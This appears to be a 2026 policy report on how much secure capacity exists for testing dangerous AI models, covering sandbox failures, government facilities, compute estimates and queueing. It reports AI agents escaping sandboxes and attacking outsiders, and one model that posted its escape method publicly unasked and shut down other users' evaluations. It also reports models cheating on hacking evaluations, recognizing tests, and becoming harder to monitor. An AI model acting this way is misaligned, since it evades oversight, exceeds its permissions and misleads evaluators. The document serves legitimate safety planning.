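Anthropic's outside hacking tests were also suspended for most of August. OpenAI had disabled ExploitGym on July 20 and did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests to restart. OpenAI's finding about Astra's hacking ability came during this period, so the need for secure testing rose just as three of the organizations best placed to do it were repairing their testbeds.

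All three ran into trouble within weeks of one another partly because they were running similar tests on models of similar ability, with similar assumptions about what an agent would try. Counting testbeds therefore overstates how many would be available in an emergency, because a model strong enough to cause an emergency may reveal the same weakness in several of them. A testbed with a different design would be a better backup than a copy of an existing one.

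Even after the testbed is repaired, testing requires access to models. Toward the end of the halt, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give AISI its newest model.

Halting the tests was still the right decision, because AISI knew that its agents could act against the public and that it could not block them in real time. It would have lost less time if it had built the controls before it needed them. Nine weeks is a useful estimate of how long a capable, well-connected organization takes to build them under pressure.

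### Can sandboxes keep up?

Most of what went wrong in July came from mistakes that security engineers have known how to avoid for decades. OpenAI let many sandboxes share one service and one set of credentials, left its best monitoring switched off, and allowed a test to continue after an alert. AISI gave agents an open connection and never told them not to use it against outsiders. If the incidents were lapses of this kind, the redesigned testbeds should prevent most repeats.

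AISI's virtual machines were never breached, because no agent attacked them. OpenAI's models were far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. Testers can apply part of this finding by telling agents to stay inside the range, which need not reduce their effort within it. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in when they saw what the others were doing. Good instructions reduce how often an agent tries to get out, but they don't protect against one that ignores them.

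The more pessimistic reading is that sandboxes will keep failing as models improve. The best evidence comes from July 5 to July 8, when OpenAI's staff, who knew about an intrusion, repaired the flaws they had found and rebuilt the service, and agents then found a different way out almost at once. Repairing known flaws works when new ones are rare and hard to find, but much less well against a model that can find them in a few days during a test designed to make it look for them. The defeat of AISI's hardest range in December suggests that this ability is still growing.

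Monitoring may also get weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are fading in the unreleased models AISI tested. OpenAI's new safeguards rely heavily on reading what agents write as they reason. The calculation that monitoring would have caught the July agents a day early will no longer apply to later models if they reason less openly. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues more broadly that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

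Commentators were pessimistic early on. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the OpenAI incident implied. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objects to the common practice of dismissing such worries by saying that a feared ability would take "magic". AI companies have since reached several supposedly magical milestones by normal methods. That is a fair warning against complacency, but it doesn't show that any particular sandbox will fail.

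The lapses are enough to explain what happened in July, and the pessimists are probably right about sandboxes built the way OpenAI's was. Its design relied on complicated software having no flaw that an agent could find, which becomes less likely with every new model. The redesigned testbeds rely on this less, because an agent should now need several flaws at once to escape and people should notice sooner. Outside experts could help show whether that is enough by attacking the new environments with the strongest available models and publishing how far they got. A year without incidents would be weaker evidence, since OpenAI's agents were out of bounds for weeks before the people in charge understood what was happening.

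If testers already believe a model is dangerous, they can put the sandbox on an air-gapped network without settling this argument first. A model that exploited a flaw in a package store there could reach only other machines in the same room. But testers would have to rewrite any test that relies on a live internet connection. A simulated internet good enough to replace that connection would take months to build, so testers would need to have it ready before the model exists.

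## How much high-assurance capacity exists, and who can use it?

There is no public evidence of a facility that can run a frontier model, claims to withstand attacks by a determined state, and accepts other companies' dangerous models for testing. Several organizations have part of what such a facility would need. Developers have the chips, a few governments have guarded buildings and staff with security clearances, and testing institutes have people who know what to look for in a model.

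Any inventory will be incomplete because some government sites are classified and companies rarely disclose how much of their computing is isolated. In the table below, "unknown" means the operator has not published a figure, and some of the unpublished figures may be large.

### What is publicly known

| Operator | Kind of facility | Size | Assurance claimed | Who may use it | Date of evidence |
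|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Internal clusters, partly isolated for risky work | Isolated part unknown | The companies' own standards | Own staff, invited testers | 2025–2026 |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory (US) | Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network | 2,560 accelerators | Fit for classified work | Researchers from three national laboratories | August 2025 |
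| US National Nuclear Security Administration | Tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks | Unknown | Unknown | The agency's specialists | 2025 |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified tests of hacking ability | Unknown | Unknown | Government staff; developers volunteer models | August 2026 |
| CAISI (US) | Testing team with access to classified environments | About $15 million a year; chips unknown | Not stated | Own staff, experts from other agencies | May–July 2026 |
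| US federally funded research centers | Secure sites for defense work | Unknown | Fit for defense contracts | Sponsoring agencies | October 2026 |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Commercial clouds for classified US work | Unknown | Government approval for classified data | US agencies and contractors | Undated |
| Public cloud providers | Secure enclaves on rented servers | Up to 8 protected chips working together; total unknown | Excludes physical attacks | Paying customers | June 2026 |
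| AISI (UK) | Testbeds for agents | More than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Rebuilt in 2026; no level stated | Own staff | October 2026 |
| University of Bristol (UK) | Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer | 5,444 accelerators | Not stated | AISI with priority, researchers, start-ups | 2025–2026 |
| Independent evaluators | Teams working largely through developers' servers | Unknown | Not stated | Depends on each developer | July 2026 |
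| EU, China, Japan, Singapore | Government-backed testing bodies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Undated |

None of this evidence places a facility at SL4 or SL5. The two machines with known sizes are also small by the industry's standards. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest ordinary AI data center in operation, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026. If each accelerator and its processor draw about 1 kilowatt, Venado's accelerators need 2.6 megawatts and Isambard-AI's need 5.4, which together is less than 1% of the Colossus 2 figure. Containing one model takes far less power than training models and serving millions of customers, so small size does not rule out either machine. The conditions on who may use them, and for what, matter more.

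### Classified machines in the United States

OpenAI's installation of o3 on Venado, a computer at Los Alamos, is the clearest public case of a developer putting its model weights inside a classified government site. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier in the year, was running the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes Venado as a shared resource for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI had announced the plan in January, so the installation took about seven months on an existing computer.

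The arrangement shows that a developer and a government can agree on terms for moving weights into a sealed site. But o3 was already on sale to the public, so the laboratories had little new capability to contain. The laboratories use it as a research tool to study, for example, how plutonium ages. Neither announcement mentions testing unreleased models or agents. In an emergency, the laboratories would probably have to interrupt national security work to free up computing capacity. Los Alamos's next planned machine is for basic science.

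The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, has also tested whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Such tests depend more on secret knowledge than on special computers, because only people who know how the weapons work can judge whether an answer is accurate enough to be dangerous. It is unknown how many chips the tests used or how the agency and Anthropic protected the models' weights.

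Amazon, Microsoft and Google run separate clouds for classified US government work. These clouds have cleared staff and isolated networks, so they seem well suited to holding a dangerous model, but classification keeps out many of the people who would be most useful. Many of a developer's own researchers, who know the model best, are not US citizens, and foreign testers such as AISI's would face the same barrier.

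Federally funded research centers may be another source of capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department use them as independent assessors of AI models, and names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers don't depend on developers' money, and according to the Federation they already have the secure facilities and technical staff that evaluation requires. The Federation may be right about the staff, but its claim about facilities is harder to accept without knowing how many chips the centers have, since a site approved for secret documents and ordinary computers may have nowhere to run a frontier model.

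### Britain's institute and its borrowed supercomputer

Among government testers whose resources are publicly known, AISI has the most. Besides its staff and budget, it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in national programs. The largest known machine in those programs is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,444 Nvidia H100 chips according to *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a UK government call for research projects.

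AISI shares the machine with many other users. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers each successful research project between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours over six or twelve months. Start-ups backed by a government fund can get up to 1 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The whole machine supplies about 48 million chip-hours a year if it runs continuously, so 34 of the largest projects would fill it.

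Priority access should give AISI computing time ahead of other users, but it does not make a shared research computer safe for a dangerous model. Testing one there would require separating part of the machine from other users, vetting the people who maintain it and persuading a developer to send its weights. None of these announcements states a security level or describes plans for these steps, so Isambard-AI is better evidence of Britain's computing capacity than of its ability to contain a dangerous model.

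### CAISI, the smaller American counterpart

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US government. It is part of NIST, the standards institute, and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The same document announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, following earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with fewer or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations.

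AISI counted more than 30 systems tested in its first two years. Comparing that total with CAISI's is a poor way to judge their relative capacity, because evaluations vary so much in length and depth. Budgets are a better guide. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times the size. It also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their mid-2026 models list weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, so this is only a rough sign of how much each contributed.

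IFP, an American think tank, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year for the tasks in the administration's 2025 AI plan, or $26 million for a minimal version that would run basic tests. CAISI has about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so CAISI's entire budget would pay for about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing.

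Even IFP's larger budget includes little for infrastructure. It sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $5.7 million a year. If renting an accelerator costs $2.50 an hour, that would pay for about 260 running all year, a tenth of the number in Venado. IFP's summary has no separate item for a secure building. IFP also assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates. AISI's experience with its cyber ranges suggests that hacking tests, at least, need them much sooner, so $84 million may be too low.

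### Outside Britain and the United States

Less public information exists about other governments. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them, a power that neither the US nor the UK government has over models before release. It is unknown whether the Commission has anywhere secure to hold a dangerous model. Japan and Singapore have government-backed AI safety institutes, and China has several state-linked bodies that test models, but the size and security of their facilities are also unknown.

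Some of these countries cooperate on methods. AISI lists a joint exercise in testing agents in 2025 and a July 2026 meeting in Seoul of an international network on AI measurement. Shared methods would help several institutes study a model at once, but they do not give a country without a secure site the right to use another country's site.

### What Washington set up in 2026

On June 2, 2026, the White House set the terms for government testing in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted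 partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government must protect the models it receives against leaks, hackers and insiders, but the order doesn't specify where they will run. It also rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing or approval.

If a developer granted the full thirty days, that would be just enough time for one thorough investigation on AISI's usual timetable. The window is tied to release, so the order provides no obvious way to examine a model that a company intends to keep for itself, like the research model behind most of OpenAI's July incident. Because the threshold is based on hacking, it would also exclude a model that is dangerous because of its biological knowledge.

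*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets rather than new money, and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as the classified tests. The paper also describes a presidential memorandum of June 5 that tells defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on data center security. This might mean technical support and joint testing, which could improve security at a developer's own site.

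While the NSA's role grew, CAISI's became less public. In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication where possible. The restriction cannot have been absolute, because in July AISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that it had conducted with CAISI. The restriction affects infrastructure indirectly, since other testers can't learn from CAISI's unpublished methods and mistakes.

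The administration finished its voluntary testing framework by August 3. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that a White House official gave no immediate details of the measures or of how the government would report results. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on September 10. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, then obtained 132 pages of records through a freedom of information request and a lawsuit. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out, though the records confirmed that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

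The White House told developers in August that the program would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall them afterward.

| Arrangement | Procedure | Facilities |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with five developers | Tests before and after release, often without safeguards | Allow the use of classified environments, but create none |
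| Executive Order 14409, June | Classified threshold; voluntary access for up to 30 days | None specified |
| Presidential memorandum, June | Cooperation with industry on data center security | Possible help for existing sites |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, July | Unpublished data for grading models in selected areas | Test material only |
| Voluntary testing framework, August | Largely secret | Unknown |

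*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes NIST's July platform, which could help keep tests fair but has no evident role in containment. Judging by what is public, the government spent 2026 deciding who should examine models and when, and gave much less attention to where.

The NSA may have filled this gap in secret, since it has long experience of running classified computers. But in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or using one to test classified networks. Only running its own copy would require the agency to protect the weights itself.

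### The squeeze on outside testers

Independent evaluators have fewer resources than governments, and their access to models got worse in 2026. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a new model, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on each person's use.

These caps can ruin a test even when the tester seems to have enough time. Suppose a hacking test has 898 tasks, like the one in OpenAI's July incident, and each takes 10 million tokens. On a connection that allows 1 million tokens a minute, the test would take just over six days, or nearly 19 if three groups shared the connection equally. A tester with one week would then have to drop most of the tasks or stop each attempt early, and either would make the model look less capable than it is.

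Costs are also rising. In July AISI warned that cheap tests may understate a model's ability to hack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI had found that giving agents more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast that ability seemed to grow. It has since released a tool that reduces computing use by stopping a test once the estimate is stable. The tool helps with routine measurements, but less with rare, dangerous behavior that might appear only after many attempts.

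The harder tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one request was for a test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and governments such as Russia's and North Korea's also bid for them. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, up to an eighth of CAISI's annual budget. EquiStamp would then have to guard a collection of working attacks that several governments want. One frontier company dismissed the problem and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet, which is roughly what went wrong in July.

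Evaluators' own testbeds can also fail. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Meta disclosed in August that a configuration mistake during testing by the security firm Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw there. Irregular specializes in this kind of work, so smaller evaluators probably can't assume that their testbeds are safer.

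Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, says the deadlines are short and the connections limited because companies give access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator who demands three more weeks before a major release may not be invited back.

### Are buildings really the bottleneck?

A government with an empty, perfectly secure data center might still be unable to test a dangerous model because it lacks the model, the legal power to get it, the people to examine it or a useful test. If one of these is always scarcer than secure space, new secure data centers would sit idle. There is good evidence for each of the four shortages.

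In September 2026, AISI had money, experts and priority on a supercomputer, but it did not have access to Anthropic's new model, Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, although it gave access to similar American organizations. AISI still published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later that month. Governments can also lose access to models made by companies in their own country. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the US administration's export dispute with Anthropic.

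US testing is voluntary. Commentators in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reviewed an earlier version of the plan and could not identify a clear legal basis for forcing developers to submit models. The government did make Anthropic suspend two models in June, so it can apparently stop a model more easily than it can examine one. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, and that the results had little influence on the decision. Better facilities would not have given those results more influence.

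**Skilled staff.** Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI's basic annual funding had stayed at $10 million for three years. A bill would raise it to $20 million, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. CAISI has also lost two directors. The White House removed one after four days in April, and Khanna (2026), in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, complained in August that the next had resigned after three months, leaving the head of NIST temporarily in charge.

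**The science of measurement.** AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so some successes did not show the ability being tested. In another AISI experiment, a sandboxed agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite efforts to hide such clues. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere, and a more secure facility would not prevent that. Chan told Axios that models already cheat more and increasingly recognize tests. Good scores can also stop being informative. Cisco built its own security benchmark because existing ones no longer separated strong models from very strong ones.

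All four shortages are real, but for routine testing before a release, access usually seems to run out first. A tester with only a week and a capped connection has little use for an air-gapped building. That is not a reason to put off building secure space, since a lack of it makes each of the other shortages worse.

A developer that doubts a tester's security can reasonably refuse to share a version of its model without safeguards, and has even more reason to withhold the weights. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, AISI was still repairing its testbed after the July incident. The timing does not prove that this was Anthropic's reason for refusing, but it would have been a fair one. A site that developers trusted would remove this objection, and any who still refused would have to give a better reason. Legal power to compel access also depends on secure sites, because a court or minister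 who ordered a company to hand over a model would need somewhere safe to put it.

The site also affects who can run tests and how much testing they can do. Experts without clearance can't work in a classified facility, so the shortage of testers is worst at the most secure sites. If better tests require ten times as much computing, they will need ten times as many secure chips or ten times as long on the same ones. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, which might put the testers closer to the machines.

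Looking for one bottleneck can be misleading. Suppose the model, a secure place, a qualified team and a sound test each have an 80% chance of being available at short notice. If these chances are independent, all four will be available only 41% of the time. Guaranteeing any one of them, such as the secure place, raises this to 51%, and guaranteeing two raises it to 64%. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a test needs everything at once.

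An emergency would also make secure space the first constraint, ahead of access and authority. A developer frightened by its own model has strong reason to give experts access, and officials who would normally argue about authority may act within hours, as they did in June, but no one can add secure space that quickly. A lack of it was the immediate constraint at least twice in 2026, during AISI's nine-week halt and while OpenAI's Astra workloads waited for better-protected environments.

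So the skeptics are right about ordinary months but probably wrong about the first weeks of a crisis. The shortages also take different amounts of time to fix. A developer can grant access in a day, and agencies can lend each other experts in weeks or months, but the most secure sites are years away. Better measurement may take just as long, and nobody can say when it will be ready. If a government settles access and staffing before it starts on secure space, it could have the developer's cooperation and enough staff but no secure place to put the model.

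## How much capacity would one dangerous model need?

The capacity needed depends mostly on what people want to do with the model. Keeping its weights safe takes a few drives and a guarded room. Running it for experts to study takes between one server and several racks of accelerators. Continuing to train it, or serving it to customers, under the same protection could take more than 100,000 accelerators. There are no public measurements of these tasks for a model that needed containment, so the estimate below rests partly on assumptions. Any assumption without a named source is illustrative.

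### Three jobs of very different size

**Storing the weights** is cheap and needs no accelerators. The 2-terabyte model from earlier sections fits on one drive, and 50 copies saved during training would take up 100 terabytes, which fits in a small cabinet of drives. Most of the cost is in guards, control of the encryption keys and the search for stray copies. That search took OpenAI ten days in July.

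**Studying the model** means running it, usually as many agents at once, while testers look for dangerous abilities.

**Using the model at scale** means continuing a training run if the danger appears during training, or continuing to serve customers if it appears after release. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, a tenth of that would pay for about 180,000 accelerators running one model all quarter. At a kilowatt each, they would draw 180 megawatts, about a fifth of the power of Colossus 2. No known site could protect that many chips against state attackers, so a developer whose main product turned out to be dangerous would have to switch it off or keep running it where it was.

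### A worked example of studying one model

The first limit is memory. In practice the 2-terabyte model needs eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. That leaves about 300 gigabytes as working memory, where the system keeps track of what each agent has read. Long sessions fill this memory quickly, and running many agents at once would require more chips.

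The second limit is the amount of work. Suppose testers run five test suites of 500 runs each, and each run takes an agent 10 hours, for a total of 25,000 agent-hours. Testers would need about 75 agents running at once to finish in 14 days, or about 208 to finish in five.

Real tests are about this size. Anthropic's three main published hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release in April 2026, total just over 2,100 runs. Ten hours per run is also plausible. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, each attempt at a cyber range could use up to 100 million tokens. Most of these are probably text that the model rereads at every step. If each step uses about 27,000 tokens, the average in one set of recorded coding sessions, 100 million tokens would cover about 3,700 steps, or one every ten seconds for ten hours.

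That average comes from Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a benchmark of how many coding agents a system can serve before they become too slow. NVIDIA reports that on this benchmark, at about 30 tokens a second per agent, each GB300 chip serves 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, while each older H200 serves 1.4. At the GB300 rate, two chips would be enough for 75 agents and four would be enough for 208. The eight chips needed to hold the weights would therefore be enough for either deadline.

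An emergency team probably couldn't match that rate. The GB300 result comes from a 72-chip rack that Nvidia's engineers had tuned, and a model that had only recently raised concern would have no such tuning. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also smaller than the example model. Its 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 0.8 terabytes in the compact format SemiAnalysis tested.

A second benchmark gives a more cautious figure. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* measured 19,064 tokens a second on each GB300 chip for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. An agent that processes 100 million tokens in ten hours averages about 2,800 a second, so one chip could serve about seven agents. This assumes that SemiAnalysis counts reread text, which the size of its figure suggests. With six agents per chip, to be safe, the 14-day schedule needs about 13 chips, or two eight-chip servers, and the five-day schedule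 needs about 35 chips, or five servers.

The site also has to run the simulated machines that the agents attack. If each of the 208 agents has its own range of 20 machines, that adds 4,160 virtual machines. Sending the agents' commands to those machines is easier. At 30 tokens a second each, the agents write at most 6,240 tokens a second, which, when compressed, would just fit within the strictest outbound cap worked out earlier for a model of this size.

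Chips also sit idle for much of an evaluation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation with six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all. The runs take about a day in theory, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to set up access, learn how the model behaves, and fix the software that runs the tasks when it breaks. Several people also check suspicious runs for cheating. Doubling the number of chips would save METR half a day at best, so a secure site would still be occupied for most of that time.

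### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the closest real case. Early signs in training suggested an unusually capable model, so Anthropic waited 24 hours before letting staff run the first usable version as an agent on internal systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes about a dozen quick assessments during that time. For example, staff replayed a week of real internal coding requests and pressed the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. They found no coherent hidden goals, and internal use began on February 24.

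The review missed the worst behavior. Staff later observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, the model was told to escape a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. It got broad internet access from a machine meant to reach only a few services, sent the message, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. When a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, it took down similar evaluations for every user. The model's weights were on a separate, more secure system, and it showed no ability to reach them.

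Anthropic concluded that a 24-hour window had favored looking for blatant failures, and that rare behavior only shows up in a large number of transcripts. During training, the model got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes. If that rate held in testing, testers would have only a 22% chance of catching it even once in the 2,500 runs of the worked example. For a 95% chance, they would need about 30,000 runs.

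METR, Epoch AI and other outside groups, including government organizations, tested the model before its release. In one set of outside tests, the model could use known flaws and configuration mistakes to escape a sandbox, but could not find a new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date. Anthropic describes the outside tests of automated AI research as "severely time constrained". The number of days each group had is not public, but internal use began only six weeks before the announcement on April 7, so few groups can have had longer than that.

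Testing continued after the announcement. In AISI's tests, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and its performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports a second round in May, when a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a range that the first version had failed to solve. An emergency planner should therefore expect one model to need the facility more than once.

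Even a tightly restricted release can take far more computing than a thorough study. Anthropic limited access to the model through a program for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners besides Anthropic and mentions more than 40 other organizations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports a later invitation to another 150, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. At $25 per million input tokens, the full amount would buy 4 trillion input tokens, 16 times as many tokens as the whole worked example.

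The restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview limited who could use it much more than where it ran. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's service or the commercial clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced its availability on Amazon's standard platform for AI applications, and Gerstenhaber (2026) announced a private preview for selected Google Cloud customers.

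Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum got past the restrictions on the day of the announcement and were still using the model two weeks later. It helped that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group also used leaked knowledge of the company's habits to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, and there is no report that it obtained the weights.

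Government access was uneven. The NSA was using Mythos by mid-April, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the main US civilian agency for cyber defense, had no access. By June the NSA had permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks, according to The Next Web (2026). That is the only sign of a high-security site in the episode, and it is unclear whether the NSA held a copy of the weights there.

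Much of what a planner would want to know is still secret, including the model's size, how many chips the tests used and how well protected the sites were. Anthropic publicly attributed the limited release to the model's hacking ability, but cost may also have been a reason. An unpublished Anthropic draft, quoted by The Information, called the model "very expensive" to serve and said the company would have to make it much more efficient before any general release. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model with new safeguards to the public on June 9, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), nine weeks after the announcement.

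The case supports the view that a developer can study a dangerous model with modest computing power. It provides little evidence about how hard the same work would be inside an air-gapped building, because Anthropic never publicly tried that.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the 14-day schedule with six agents per chip.

| Change | Accelerators needed |
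|---|---|
| None | About 13 |
| Finish in 5 days | About 35 |
| Serve agents at Nvidia's published GB300 rate | 8, because of memory |
| Use H200 chips at their published rate | About 54 |
| Weights of 10 terabytes | At least 35, because of memory |
| 30,000 runs, to catch a 1-in-10,000 behavior | About 149 |
| A team of 50 agents in every run | About 620 |

Team size and the rarity of the behavior matter most, and testers don't know either in advance. The type of chip also matters a lot, although Artificial Analysis cautions that its H200 system may have more room to improve because no vendor had tuned it. A secure site with old chips could be nearly useless for a very large model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that Hopper chips, the generation in Britain's Isambard-AI, struggled to serve Kimi K3 at all.

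The size of the model also affects which facilities can be used. A commenter in *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a LessWrong discussion, presumes that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters. This is speculation, but a model that size would take up 10 terabytes at one byte per parameter. That is too large for the eight chips that secure enclaves could cover in June, so renting a protected server, the easiest option in an emergency, wouldn't be possible.

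Falling inference costs make any fixed test cheaper. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so each unit of computing power served about 1.8 times as many agents. But testers tend to use the savings to run larger tests. When AISI sees a model still improving at 100 million tokens, it has good reason to allow more next time. Developers are also competing for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

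Larger agent teams increase the capacity needed, probably by more than other factors reduce it. If attackers can use 50 agents together, a test with one agent understates the danger, and testing with all 50 multiplies the work by 50. Communication between agents also adds risk, as OpenAI learned in July. Even so, 620 chips would be only about a quarter of the accelerators in the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. Enough chips exist to study one dangerous model, but they have to be in a secure building and available for the work.

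### Why a busy facility fails in an emergency

Suppose a secure site runs one evaluation at a time, in order of arrival. In the simplest queueing model, evaluations arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If the site is in use for a fraction u of the time, each new evaluation has an average of u/(1 − u) evaluations ahead of it, including the one in progress. Its average wait is therefore u/(1 − u) times the average length of an evaluation.

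| Share of time in use | Average wait, in job lengths | Average wait if evaluations average two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 weeks |
| 80% | 4 | 8 weeks |
| 95% | 19 | 38 weeks |

The wait grows so steeply because a busy site has almost no spare time to catch up when several long jobs arrive close together. An owner who has to justify an expensive building will want it in use 95% of the time, and on ordinary days this looks like good management. But a developer with a dangerous model would then wait almost nine months on average.

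Real waits would differ from these figures. If every evaluation took exactly two weeks, the waits would be half as long, though still 19 weeks at 95% use. Putting emergencies first would help much more. The dangerous model would then wait only for the current job to finish, which at 95% use takes just under two weeks on average. Staff could also interrupt the current job, but they would first have to remove another developer's weights and clear the machines. Few developers would want to send a model to a site that might interrupt its test.

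Two dangerous models arriving in the same month could overwhelm even a site reserved for them. Suppose the site is empty, each evaluation takes exactly two weeks, and the models arrive at random times in a 30-day month. The second model has a 72% chance of having to wait, and if it does, the average wait is nearly eight days. If both arrive together at an ordinary site that is 80% busy and has no priority rule, the first waits eight weeks on average and the second waits ten.

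Assuming that dangerous models arrive at random times is probably too optimistic, since competing developers tend to reach similar abilities at about the same time. By mid-May, AISI was comparing Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Skeptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. METR published an early measurement of Mythos Preview on May 8 but had none yet for GPT-5.5. It attributes such gaps to limited capacity.

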